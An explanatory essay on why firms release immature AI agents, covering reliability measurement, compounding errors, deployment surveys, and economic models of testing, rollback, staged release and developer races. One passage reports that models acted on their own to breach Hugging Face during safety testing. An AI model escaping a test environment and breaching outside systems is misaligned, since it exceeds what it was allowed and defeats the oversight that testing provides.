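# How deployment economics pressure firms to release immature AI agents

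## What an immature agent is and how often firms release one

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps of a task by itself, using tools such as a browser, a database or a payment system. Companies use agents for software, paperwork and customer service, usually to raise productivity, the reason given by 80% of practitioners in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a study of deployed agents. Agents make mistakes, and a firm has to decide how many to find and fix before deploying one. Testing takes time and money, and while it continues, people keep doing work that the agent could have done.

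An airline's customer-service agent, for example, might handle a customer's request for a refund on a flight the airline cancelled. The agent finds the booking, checks the customer's identity, reads the fare rules, works out the amount and sends the refund. The developer is the company that built the agent and sells it, and the deployer is the airline that uses it. After release, the airline can monitor the agent by having staff or software check its refunds for errors. If there are too many errors, the airline can carry out a rollback, which means withdrawing the agent or returning to its earlier way of working, here human staff with a refund form.

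An immature agent is one that a firm releases when more testing would have lowered its failure rate or improved the firm's knowledge of that rate. An agent that mishandles one refund in fifty is immature if another month of testing would have reduced that to one in two hundred. The same agent is mature if more testing would have improved neither the rate nor the firm's knowledge of it, though it may still be a bad purchase. An airline that never measured its agent's error rate has released an immature agent even if the rate turns out to be excellent. Read strictly, the term covers nearly every software release, because a little more testing almost always finds something. Immaturity is therefore a matter of degree, and a firm that releases an immature agent has not necessarily made a mistake.

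### Why an average score hides immaturity

Developers and researchers mostly grade agents by average score, the share of test tasks that the agent completes. Reliability is a separate measure of how consistently an agent gets the same task right across repeated runs and changed conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an airline agent that receives the same refund request five times under identical conditions, approves it three times and denies it twice.

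Their measure of outcome consistency is the average of $(2p-1)^2$ over all tasks, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on a task over repeated runs. A task that the agent always gets right or always gets wrong scores 1, and a task it gets right half the time scores 0. Suppose two agents both average 60%. One handles every domestic booking correctly and fails on every international one, so its consistency is 1. The other has a 60% chance of success on any booking, so its consistency is 0.04. The airline could use the first agent immediately by sending international bookings to staff, but no subset of bookings would be safe to give the second. Over five attempts at the same request, the second agent would succeed at least once 99% of the time but all five times only 8% of the time, so how reliable it appears depends heavily on which figure the developer publishes.

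In an average, a misspelt name and a refund to the wrong person's account also count as one failure each. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most are harmless and a few are catastrophic. Because rare failures are hard to find by testing, a firm can have a very good estimate of the average and almost no idea about the most damaging errors. If the agent sends a large sum to the wrong account once in 1,000 requests, a trial of 130 requests has an 88% chance of missing the problem, and the airline would need about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once.

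### How errors add up over a long task

Agents work in steps, and a small error rate per step can become a large error rate per task. If a task has $N$ necessary steps, and each succeeds with probability $p$ regardless of what happened before, the agent completes the task with probability $p^N$. With 95% success per step, an agent completes a 20-step task 36% of the time. With 99%, it completes the task 82% of the time.

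| Success per step | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 36% | 8% | 1% |
| 99% | 90% | 82% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the same point in March 2025 when he compared a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps to compound interest (Lazzaro, 2025, *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn't match the hype*). Under the formula, such a plan has practically no chance of finishing without an error. Yet Anthropic's page for its current model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, describes an agent that can run engineering work for days. Work of that length presumably involves a very large number of steps, so the formula must leave something out.

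One thing $p^N$ leaves out is recovery. If our refund agent errs on 5% of steps but notices and repairs four in five of those errors before moving on, only 1% of steps leave a lasting error, and the clean-finish rate over 20 steps rises from 36% to 82%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats $p^N$ only as a baseline and offers a simple model in which an error moves the agent from a clean state into a contaminated one, from which it either recovers or fails. In this model, long-run survival depends mainly on the recovery rate. But the paper also cites a set of 2,518 recorded runs in which agents seldom noticed their errors, and in many cases one early error was enough to make the run fail. There are also errors the agent can't repair itself. It can correct a wrong refund amount before it sends the money, but afterwards the airline has to ask for the money back.

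Independence also fails when one error makes the next more likely. An agent that misreads the fare class at step three may do every later calculation correctly but on the wrong fare. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a related effect, self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors raise the chance of later ones. Based on a manual check of annotated failures, the paper estimates that a similar effect occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks. It cautions that judging whether a single step was correct is subjective on these tasks.

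Clustered errors can also help the firm. In the extreme case, the agent gets every step wrong on 5% of requests and every step right on the rest. Its success rate per step is still 95%, but it finishes 95% of tasks without an error instead of 36%.

Researchers have not settled how a real agent's risk of failure changes over the course of a task. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent faces a constant risk of failure for each minute that the task would take a human. Under that assumption, the longest task an agent can do with 80% success is about a third as long as the longest it can do with 50%. Ord has since concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a comparison across tasks cannot show this. If requests vary in difficulty, the hard ones fail early and the easy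 ones remain, so the failure rate seems to drop even though the agent has not become safer on any given request. A firm therefore cannot reliably estimate an agent's success on a long task from its per-step error rate in a short demonstration, and has to run the long task many times.

### Measured reliability in 2026

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University ran repeated tests of this sort on 15 models from several developers, using two benchmarks. GAIA involves web browsing, files and multi-step reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service, where an agent's actions have consequences within the simulation, such as refunds and cancellations. The team used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted each task five times. The team also rewrote the instructions in five equivalent wordings, made tools fail at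 random 20% of the time, changed the format of the data, and asked each agent how confident it was in its answer. From the results, they calculated twelve metrics covering consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily but reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on the structured customer-service tasks and almost absent on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Most handled broken tools well, but several did noticeably worse when the same instruction was reworded. Newer models were better at estimating their overall success rate, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which of their answers were wrong, an ability an airline would need to pass doubtful cases to staff. On τ-bench, the newest models broke the fewest rules and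 serious violations were rare, but the most common violation for every model was a wrong charge or refund.

These results need caution because the team used two benchmarks, with one software set-up for each, and relied on another AI model to judge rule violations. An early summary by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan in *New Paper* put outcome consistency between 30% and 75%, but that range predates a correction to the consistency calculation. The tests also predate the models now on sale. The team acknowledges that a straight-line projection of its trend would reach full reliability in about three years, but it doubts that progress will be linear because it expects the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. It also thinks reliability will remain a separate concern for unattended work in high-stakes settings until accuracy reaches between 99.9% and 99.999%.

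Agents' raw ability, meanwhile, has improved very fast. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis, and human evaluators judge whether the result is at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared in October 2025, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8% with better supporting software around the model. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

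That is a sixteenfold rise in about thirteen months. But the 41.3% pass rate is an average, so it does not show whether the agent would pass the same project twice, and evaluators still judged almost 59% of the projects to fall short. Results for office work are similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Neither result is strong evidence about how agents handle refunds, which are much simpler than an architect's drawings. A deployer chooses which tasks to hand over, and an agent that fails at most freelance projects could still be mature at one narrow job.

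### Evidence that firms release early

The most direct evidence comes from a vendor. Monte Carlo's *Agents in Production* (2026) surveyed 260 people at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. The respondents were 165 engineers and technical leads who build or run agents and 95 managers and executives (Knowles, 2026, *Survey finds firms deploy AI agents before ready*). Writing for Monte Carlo in *Two-Thirds of Orgs Ship Agents Before They are Ready to Support Them*, Sekuj (2026) reported that 64% of all respondents, and 75% of developers and engineers, said their organisation had deployed agents "faster than their teams felt fully prepared to support".

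Monte Carlo sells software for monitoring data and AI systems, so it gains if readers conclude that firms monitor too little. Its summary of the method does not explain how it recruited respondents. A bigger problem is that Monte Carlo asked whether a team felt prepared to support the agent, which news coverage shortened to agents going out before firms "felt ready". An airline's engineers might feel unprepared to support an agent that makes almost no errors, or well prepared to support a poor one. Plenty of ordinary software would also fall short of "fully prepared", and without a comparison figure for, say, payroll systems, it is hard to know how much of the 64% is specific to agents. The figure is a share of people, not agents, and does not show whether the early release lost money.

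Some of the other answers relate more closely to immaturity as defined above. Only 46% of builders said their organisation had documented and agreed criteria for when an agent is ready, compared with 58% of leaders. A firm without such criteria has little way of knowing whether more testing would have helped. Among builders who said they had moved too fast, 63% had discovered an agent accessing data or systems they had not known about, 70% expected to substantially rebuild what they had shipped, and a smaller share could not shut off a failing agent within minutes. Sekuj gives the same 63% and 70% for builders at firms where engineering alone answers for failures. The match may be a coincidence or a labelling error, which is a reason to treat the subgroup figures with caution.

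In a survey by the consultancy Deloitte, only 16% of respondents called their business processes prepared for agents, and 5% called them highly prepared. This is consistent with the earlier evidence but has a similar weakness, because consultancies earn money by preparing processes, and a firm with unprepared processes does not necessarily have an unreliable agent.

Other surveys show considerable caution. Gartner (2025), a research and advisory firm, surveyed 360 managers of business software and found that 75% were piloting, deploying or already using some kind of agent, but only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying agents that work without human oversight. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, 68% of deployed agents ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and the organisations had deliberately given up capability to keep control. The table above suggests why. If each step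 succeeds 99% of the time and errors are independent, an agent has about a 90% chance of completing ten steps without an error, but only about a 37% chance of completing a hundred.

The two sets of findings are compatible, because a firm can release an agent before its engineers are comfortable and still confine it to short tasks whose output goes to a person. Rabanser and colleagues stress that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as a replacement. The surveys support the claim that early release is common at large firms, at least according to the people who run the agents. They give much weaker support to the claim that firms commonly give unreliable agents full control.

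The error rate alone does not determine whether an early release is profitable. While the airline keeps testing, it pays staff to handle refunds that the agent could have handled. Once the agent is live, the airline saves most of those wages but starts paying for wrong refunds, complaints, corrections by staff, and occasionally a mistake big enough to wipe out months of savings. More testing reduces the losses from errors but delays the savings. An agent that gets 3% of refunds wrong might be well worth releasing if the sums are small and the airline can easily correct mistakes, but not if a single error can empty an account. The airline can also change this balance without improving the agent, for instance by letting it pay out small refunds and sending large ones to staff.

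## When a single firm gains by releasing now instead of testing longer

A little algebra is enough to work out when the airline should switch on its refund agent, given the choice between earlier savings and fewer wrong refunds. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) does this calculation for a single AI developer before adding a competitor. The paper focuses on makers of general-purpose AI and catastrophic failures, but the same calculation applies to the airline.

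Their model has two periods and an agent that is either safe or unsafe. The firm doesn't know which, but believes the agent is unsafe with probability $\lambda$. A safe agent earns the firm 1 in each period of use. If a safe agent saves the airline a million dollars a quarter, for example, 1 stands for a million dollars. An unsafe agent costs the firm $L$ in each period of use. All agents make mistakes, so "unsafe" here has to mean that the agent has a fault bad enough to lose the firm more than it saves, such as a tendency to send refunds to the wrong accounts. $L$ counts only the firm's own losses, which may be smaller than the harm to its customers.

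The firm can release the agent at once, test it for one period and then decide, or never release it. A test finds an existing fault with probability $\beta$ and never flags a safe agent. The firm values money in the second period at $\delta$ times money in the first. If the firm releases an unsafe agent at once, the fault shows up in the first period and the firm withdraws the agent before the second.

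### Deriving the release rules

Suppose there is only one period and no test, and the agent is faulty with probability $\lambda$. Releasing it earns 1 if it is sound and loses $L$ if it is faulty, so the expected payoff is $(1-\lambda)-\lambda L$. This is positive when $\lambda < 1/(1+L)$. If a faulty agent loses three times what a sound one earns, the expected payoff is positive only when the chance of a fault is below 25%.

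A second period makes immediate release more attractive. A safe agent earns $1+\delta$ over the two periods, while an unsafe one still costs $L$ only once, because the firm withdraws it. The expected payoff from immediate release is $(1-\lambda)(1+\delta)-\lambda L$.

If the firm tests first, it gives up all first-period profit. A safe agent passes the test and earns 1 in the second period. An unsafe agent passes with probability $1-\beta$ and then costs the firm $L$. The expected payoff is $\delta[(1-\lambda)-\lambda(1-\beta)L]$, which is positive when $\lambda < 1/(1+(1-\beta)L)$. Above that level of risk, even an agent that has passed the test is not worth releasing.

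Subtracting the second payoff from the first gives the advantage of releasing at once, $(1-\lambda)-\lambda L+\delta\lambda(1-\beta)L$. The first two terms are the firm's expected first-period profit. The last term is the value of learning from use, which reveals faults that the test would have missed and that would have cost the firm $L$ in the second period if it had waited. The firm therefore gains by releasing early when $\lambda < 1/(1+[1-\delta(1-\beta)]L)$. Unless the test is perfect, this limit is higher than the one-period limit of $1/(1+L)$, so a firm can sensibly release an agent that it expects to lose money on at first.

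A weak test may not be worth running. Both payoffs fall in a straight line as $\lambda$ rises, and the payoff from immediate release starts higher. If it also reaches zero at a higher $\lambda$ than the payoff from testing, the firm never has a reason to test. Immediate release breaks even at $\lambda = (1+\delta)/(1+\delta+L)$, and testing breaks even at $\lambda = 1/(1+(1-\beta)L)$. These points coincide when $\beta = \delta/(1+\delta)$, a cut-off that Choi and colleagues call $\beta^*$. If the two periods matter equally ($\delta = 1$), a test has to catch more than half of all faults before the firm has a reason to use it.

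### A worked example

With $L=3$, $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.8$, a faulty agent loses three periods' worth of savings and the test catches four in five faults. The firm releases immediately if $\lambda$ is below 0.294, tests first if $\lambda$ is between 0.294 and 0.625, and never releases if $\lambda$ is higher.

| Chance that the agent is unsafe | Payoff from releasing now | Payoff from testing first | Best choice |
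|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | 0.68 | Release now |
| 27% | 0.65 | 0.57 | Release now |
| 40% | 0.00 | 0.36 | Test first |
| 70% | −1.50 | −0.12 | Never release |

At a risk of 27%, the airline expects to lose 0.08 in the first period, but it still does better by releasing, because a safe agent earns for two periods and an unsafe one is withdrawn after the first. Near the limit, a wrong choice does little harm. An airline that releases at a risk of 35%, when it should have tested, gives up only 0.19 of one period's savings on average. This helps because no firm knows $\lambda$ to the nearest percentage point.

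Suppose the test catches only 30% of faults. The firm skips it because that is below the 50% cut-off. It releases the agent untested if $\lambda$ is at most 0.4 and abandons it otherwise. This firm takes more risk than one with the better test when $\lambda$ is between 0.294 and 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.625, it abandons agents that the other firm would test and often release. A poor test can therefore lead to hasty release or excessive caution, depending on how risky the agent initially looked.

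### When the firm cannot withdraw the agent

All of this assumes that deployment is reversible, meaning the firm can withdraw the agent without further harm once a fault appears. Choi and colleagues note in a footnote that if it can't, the information from early release is worth nothing. They do not derive the release rule for that case, so the calculation that follows is based on their footnote and is not a result in their paper.

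An unsafe agent now costs $L$ in both periods, so the payoff from immediate release becomes $(1+\delta)[(1-\lambda)-\lambda L]$. The payoff from testing first stays the same, because an agent released in the second period runs only in that period. The payoff from immediate release minus the payoff from testing first is $(1-\lambda)-(1+\delta\beta)\lambda L$, so the firm should release immediately only if $\lambda < 1/(1+(1+\delta\beta)L)$.

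In the example, this lowers the limit from 0.294 to 0.156. An airline that puts the chance of a serious fault at 20% should therefore release immediately if it can go back to its staff and refund form, but test first if it has dismantled both. The cut-off for useful tests also disappears, so even the test that catches 30% of faults is worth running when the risk is between 0.204 and 0.323.

The airline therefore needs both the ability to switch off the agent and another way to process refunds while it is off. Money that has already gone to the wrong account may be just as hard to recover, but it is part of $L$ in both cases and affects the decision by making the loss larger.

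### Learning from use and the value of waiting

The irreversible case resembles a problem economists studied long before AI agents. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) describes a firm that can spend $800 on a factory that makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50 with equal probability and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected income is worth $1,100, so building now yields an expected gain of $300.

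But the firm can also wait a year and build only if the price rises. It then loses the first year's income and has only a 50% chance of building at all, yet the plan is worth $386 today. The extra $86 is the value of being able to decide later. Economists call this right to wait an option, after the financial contract that lets its owner buy a share later at a fixed price. Building now uses up the option. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) pointed out that the usual rule, to invest whenever expected benefits exceed costs, ignores this loss. Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* was later the first book to cover the approach in detail.

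Even here, the firm should build at once if the factory costs less than 642 dollars, because the first-year income lost by waiting outweighs the benefit of avoiding a bad investment. A rival may also take the market while the firm waits, leaving little opportunity to invest later. And the case for waiting depends on the firm being unable to undo the investment. *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* explains that the chance to expand later generally reduces the incentive to invest now, while the chance to disinvest later raises it. Being able to roll back a release cheaply is a chance to disinvest, so it makes early release more attractive.

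The widget price changes whether or not the firm builds, so the firm can learn about it just by waiting. But to find a fault in a refund agent, the firm has to test the agent or let customers run into the fault. Waiting without testing is therefore valuable only if something else changes in the meantime. For companies that buy agents, something usually does, because developers keep releasing better models.

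*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can deploy now, run a pilot, or wait. If it waits, it can choose next year's technology knowing exactly how good it is. If it deploys now, it captures only a share $\rho$ of next year's improvement, because parts of its system will be tied to the older model. Let $k$ be the company's existing skill at using AI and $d$ the skill it would gain by running the full system. Faster expected progress makes waiting more attractive relative to immediate deployment whenever $k$ times the probability that later adoption will be worthwhile exceeds $\rho(k+d)$. With $k=1$, $d=0.2$ and a 90% probability, this holds for any $\rho$ below 0.75.

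So rapid improvement in AI can be a reason to delay full deployment, provided the company can't easily swap the new model into its old system. An airline whose refund agent can switch models with little extra work gains much less by waiting. Tewari also finds that greater uncertainty about future models raises the value of both pilots and waiting, but a pilot is better than waiting only if the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. Tewari is a venture investor and leaves competition out of the economic model, so this is an argument about what one company should do, not evidence of what companies do.

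### How fast a risky technology should spread

Two papers apply similar reasoning to society as a whole and reach different conclusions about delay. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, consider an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some of the sectors that adopted it will be unable to switch back. As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming.

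A sector should switch to a new technology when the immediate gain in output exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back. That expected loss is proportional to the probability that the sector can't return to the old technology. If sectors could always return, each should switch as soon as the new technology was more productive. Because they can't always return, the best path for society is gradual and typically convex, with few sectors adopting at first and adoption speeding up once a disaster looks unlikely.

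Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this by assuming a 20% chance that a disaster will ever happen and an average wait of 20 years if it does. They also assume that a disaster would cause damage of one to five times a sector's output and that a sector has a 50% chance of getting stuck. Their formula implies that 20 years without a disaster would reduce the 20% chance to about 8%. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%. Faster growth slows adoption because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay matters less when future benefits are large. When potential damages are small, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

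The durations depend heavily on inputs that nobody knows. The 20%, for instance, doubles the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts to account for lesser disasters. Decades are also the wrong timescale for an airline's refund agent, which may be obsolete within two years. The more useful result for a single firm is that the case for going slowly comes almost entirely from irreversibility. Firms in the model follow the same rule as society but count only the damages they bear themselves, so they adopt too early.

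Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about harm as time passes, regardless of how many sectors adopt the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024; published in *Economic Policy* in 2025), Gans shows that this assumption matters a great deal. He compares it with a case in which people can discover harm only by using the technology, and are more likely to discover it when use is more widespread. The table below shows how each kind of learning affects early adoption, compared with no learning. An optimist is someone who would adopt even without learning more, and a pessimist is someone who wouldn't.

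| How people learn about harm | If adoption is reversible | If adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Only through use | Adopt sooner | Optimists hold back; pessimists may adopt sooner |
| In the laboratory, over time | No effect | Optimists hold back; no effect on pessimists |

Delay is therefore justified when the adopter would otherwise go ahead but could not reverse the decision. When adoption is reversible and only use reveals the harm, a pause just postpones the discovery. Gans's rule for that case is the same as the one for a firm with no useful test. If a harmful technology costs its user $L$ after any benefit, Gans's proof gives a limit of $(1+\delta)/(1+\delta+L)$, or 0.4 in the example. (The manuscript's statement of the result has a minus sign where the proof requires a plus.)

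The kind of learning that applies to agents probably varies by fault. Gans argues that laboratory learning works when the technology behaves the same way in the laboratory and the market, and that this is least likely when the outcome depends on how people respond. The airline can use old bookings to find out whether its agent misreads fare rules, but it is much less likely to find out in advance whether customers will learn to talk the agent into refunds they aren't owed.

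### What changes when the assumptions do

The variations below relax the one-firm model's assumptions one at a time. Choi and colleagues do not work them out, but each takes only a line or two of algebra. Unless stated otherwise, the variations keep $L=3$, $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.8$.

The two-period model exaggerates the case for skipping tests when tests are quick, because it assumes that a test takes up half of the agent's working life. Suppose the agent can run for $N$ months, a test takes one month, and the firm withdraws a faulty agent after its first month of use. The limit for immediate release is then $1/(1+\beta L)$, which is still 0.294 for the same $L$, whatever the value of $N$. But the test now has to catch only one fault in $N$ to be worth considering, so for an agent that can run for a year, the cut-off falls from 50% to about 8%. $L$ must also be measured in months of savings.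 If the airline can test in one month instead of three, its loss of three quarters' savings is counted as nine months' savings, and the limit drops to 0.122.

The assumption that an unsafe agent always causes harm in its first period matters even more, because it means that use always exposes the fault. In reality, the airline might pay the wrong people for months before anyone notices. Let $u$ be the chance that the firm discovers the fault and withdraws the agent before the second period, and suppose that the losses continue if it doesn't. The limit for immediate release becomes $1/(1+[1+\delta(\beta-u)]L)$. When $u$ is 1, this is the original rule. When $u$ is 0.8, the test's detection rate, the limit is 0.25, the same as with one period and no learning. The limit falls to 0.204 when $u$ is 0.5, and to 0.156 when $u$ is zero, which is the figure for an agent that the firm cannot withdraw.

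A firm that doesn't monitor its agent is in the same position as one that can't switch it off. Learning from real use is a good reason to release early only if the firm's monitoring catches more faults than the test would.

Real tests also raise false alarms. If the test wrongly rejects 10% of safe agents, and the firm abandons whatever fails, the range of risks in which testing is the best choice shrinks modestly, from 0.294–0.625 to 0.314–0.600. Repair makes a bigger difference. The test in the model only sorts good agents from bad ones, but real developers fix many of the faults they find. If the firm can always repair a known fault in time for the second period, whether a test or a customer found it, the limit for immediate release rises slightly to 0.313. Above that limit, the firm always tests first and never gives up on the agent. Perfect repair is unrealistic, but this case shows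 that the "never release" result applies mainly to faults the developer can't fix.

Choi and colleagues also treat a test as a single event, but a real firm has to decide when to stop testing. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) propose a stopping rule in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, based on the probability that the next task will reveal a type of failure that testing has not found. The classic estimate of this probability is the number of failure types seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. If 500 trial refunds produce five failure types that each appear once, the next request has roughly a 1% chance of revealing a new type.

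A developer who checks this estimate after every test, and stops as soon as it looks low, will often stop too early. Li and colleagues construct an upper limit that remains valid however often the developer checks. On records of real coding agents, it was tighter than the limits from the standard methods they compared it with. They extend the method to unreliable automatic graders and to test tasks that differ from real ones in a known way. The developer still has to decide what probability is low enough, which depends on $L$.

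In the model, the firm loses only time by testing. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), in July 2026 OpenAI's models acted on their own to breach Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing. Such incidents are another drawback of testing, but they are a poor argument for skipping it, since a model that breaks out of a test could presumably do the same in use. Some testers also told Axios they were getting far less time with models before release. In the model, this means a lower $\beta$, and a low enough $\beta$ makes the test pointless.

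The easiest assumption for a firm to escape is that it must release to everyone or no one. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) add the option of a limited first release, in which the chance of learning about harm rises with the number of users until it reaches certainty. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that the only way to address AI's risks properly is "to ship product and learn", and a limited release lets a firm do that with less at stake. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic, which restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, by their account to learn about its risks before a wider release. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, Gans (2026) finds that withholding, staged access and immediate release can each be best in some circumstances.

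Suppose that a serious fault would be certain to show up if the airline released its agent to 5% of customers. At a risk of 30%, full release is worth 0.50 and testing first is worth 0.52, but the 5% release is worth 0.69, because the airline learns just as much as from a full release while risking a twentieth of the loss. Since full release no longer offers any extra learning, it beats the 5% release only when the risk is below 25%, the same limit as in the one-period case.

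The minimum size of the release depends on the fault. To detect the one-in-1,000 payment error described earlier, the release would have to cover about 3,000 requests, and someone would have to check the accounts. Guerreiro and colleagues also allow for harm that emerges fully only in the long run. Customers might, for example, gradually learn to exploit the agent, and a short trial could miss this however many people took part.

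## How rivalry between developers brings release forward

An airline that delays its refund agent gives up some savings, but it will still have refunds to automate next quarter. If a developer that sells refund agents delays, the airline may sign with a competitor. Choi and colleagues add this pressure to their model by giving the developer an identical rival.

Each developer can release at once or test first. As in the one-firm model, a developer alone in the market earns 1 per period from a safe agent or loses $L$ once on an unsafe one, which it then withdraws. If both are selling, they split the market, so each earns ½ per period from a safe agent or loses $L/2$ once on an unsafe one. If only one developer released early and its agent was safe, it keeps a share $k$ of the market when the other arrives, where $k$ is between ½ and 1. The first-mover advantage is $k - ½$, the extra market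 share a developer keeps by releasing first.

A weakness in one developer's agent may well also be in the other's, because most leading language systems derive from a small set of underlying models. Choi and colleagues represent this overlap as a correlation $\rho$ between the two agents' risks, which is 0 if the risks are independent and 1 if the agents are always both safe or both unsafe. If each agent has a probability $\lambda$ of a serious fault, the chance that both are safe is $(1-\lambda)^2+\rho\lambda(1-\lambda)$. For a 30% risk, that is 49% with no correlation and 70% with perfect correlation.

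### When early release is the best reply

Suppose first that testing finds every fault. A developer without a rival would then test whenever the expected first-period payoff from releasing, $E_s=(1-\lambda)-\lambda L$, is negative. A rival adds a second-period gain from having released first:

$$E_p=\delta\,[(1-\lambda)^2+\rho\lambda(1-\lambda)]\,(k-\tfrac12)$$

The term in square brackets is the probability that both agents are safe. The expression includes it because the developers share the second-period market only in that case, and otherwise the extra share is worth nothing.

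If the rival waits, a developer gains by releasing early when $E_s+E_p>0$. The condition becomes $\tfrac12E_s+E_p>0$ if the rival also releases early, because the two developers split the first period's expected loss along with the market. A rival's early release therefore lowers the loss a developer expects from following.

In this example, $L=3$, $\delta=1$, $\lambda=0.3$, $\rho=0.5$ and $k=0.7$. Early release by itself loses money, since $E_s=0.7-0.9=-0.2$. The chance that both agents are safe is 0.595, so $E_p=0.595\times0.2=0.119$. The table gives one developer's total expected profit in each case.

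| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.3025 | 0.3215 |
| Test first | 0.2835 | 0.4025 |

The top-left number, for instance, combines three possibilities. With probability 0.595, both agents are safe and the developer earns ½ twice. With probability 0.105, only its own agent is safe, so it earns ½ and then 1, the whole market. With probability 0.3, its agent is faulty and it loses 1.5. The total is 0.595 + 0.1575 − 0.45 = 0.3025.

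A developer does slightly better by releasing if its rival releases, and clearly better by waiting if its rival waits, so both releasing and both waiting are stable outcomes. Each developer earns a third more when both wait than when both release, but neither can bring that about alone. Choi and colleagues describe the outcome where both release as a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out. A developer that waits while its rival releases gives up only 0.019, about 2% of one period's profit, whereas the race costs each developer 0.1.

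A large enough first-mover advantage removes the good outcome, in which both developers wait. Whatever its rival does, a developer does better to wait when $k$ is below 0.668 and to release early when $k$ is above 0.836, the point at which $E_p$ exceeds 0.2. Both thresholds fall as the agents become more alike.

| Correlation between the risks | Both wait if $k$ is below | Both release if $k$ is above |
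|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.704 | 0.908 |
| 0.5 | 0.668 | 0.836 |
| 1 | 0.643 | 0.786 |

Between the two limits, either outcome can occur. With independent risks, $k=0.7$ is slightly too low to cause a race. The same first-mover advantage can therefore cause a race between two agents built on the same model but not between agents with unrelated faults.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a developer with half the market bears half the loss. That is reasonable for wrong refunds, since half the customers means half the refunds, but less so for a lawsuit or a ruined reputation, which might harm a developer about as much with half the market as with all of it. Choi and colleagues do not work out that case, but if each developer bears the full $L$, following a rival's early release has a first-period payoff of 0.35 − 0.9 = −0.55. No value of $k$ can make up for that in the example. When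 $k$ is above 0.836, one developer would release and the other would wait.

When two outcomes are possible, the algebra also doesn't determine which one occurs. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Pairs of participants played a game in which each player repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps instead of 1 and earned the player more immediately, but raised that player's own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

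Participants often chose the unsafe option, even when the risk could reach 90%. They were more likely to choose it if their opponent had just done so, which is how the fear-driven race would start. However, the study's preregistered predictions were about the level of risk and players' taste for risk, and the data supported neither. The analysis of opponents' moves came afterwards. The effect in the paper's title is also fragile. Being ahead reduced unsafe choices in the full regressions, but the p-value was 0.048 when the model included the player's first move and 0.113 when it didn't. The 338 participants in these regressions were also playing a short game and did not answer to lawyers, engineers or a board.

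### When each developer waits for the other

Rivalry can also delay release. If two developers' agents have the same faults, one developer can let the other release first and learn from that rival's customers whether its own agent is safe. Waiting is attractive when the developer's own tests are poor.

This example keeps $L=3$, $\delta=1$ and $k=0.7$, but the risks are perfectly correlated, each agent has a 35% chance of a serious fault, and testing catches only 75% of faults. A developer that releases alone expects to earn 0.055, compared with 0.095 if both wait. If its rival releases, it expects 0.125 from releasing too and 0.195 from waiting. Waiting is better in both cases, so neither releases, and their combined expected profit is 0.19 instead of the 0.25 they would expect if at least one released. Each would benefit if the other released, but a developer that releases alone bears all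 the risk and receives less than a quarter of the combined profit.

With perfect correlation and these values, a race to the bottom is possible only if tests catch more than about 85% of faults. This is because Choi and colleagues define such a race by comparing what developers earn with what they could have earned by waiting, and developers gain little by waiting if tests miss many faults. Across the full model, better tests mostly have no consistent effect on either problem.

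For the general case, Choi and colleagues set $L=1$ and $\delta=1$ and consider risks above 50%, where early release loses money in the first period. The type of problem that can arise then depends on the risk and the first-mover advantage.

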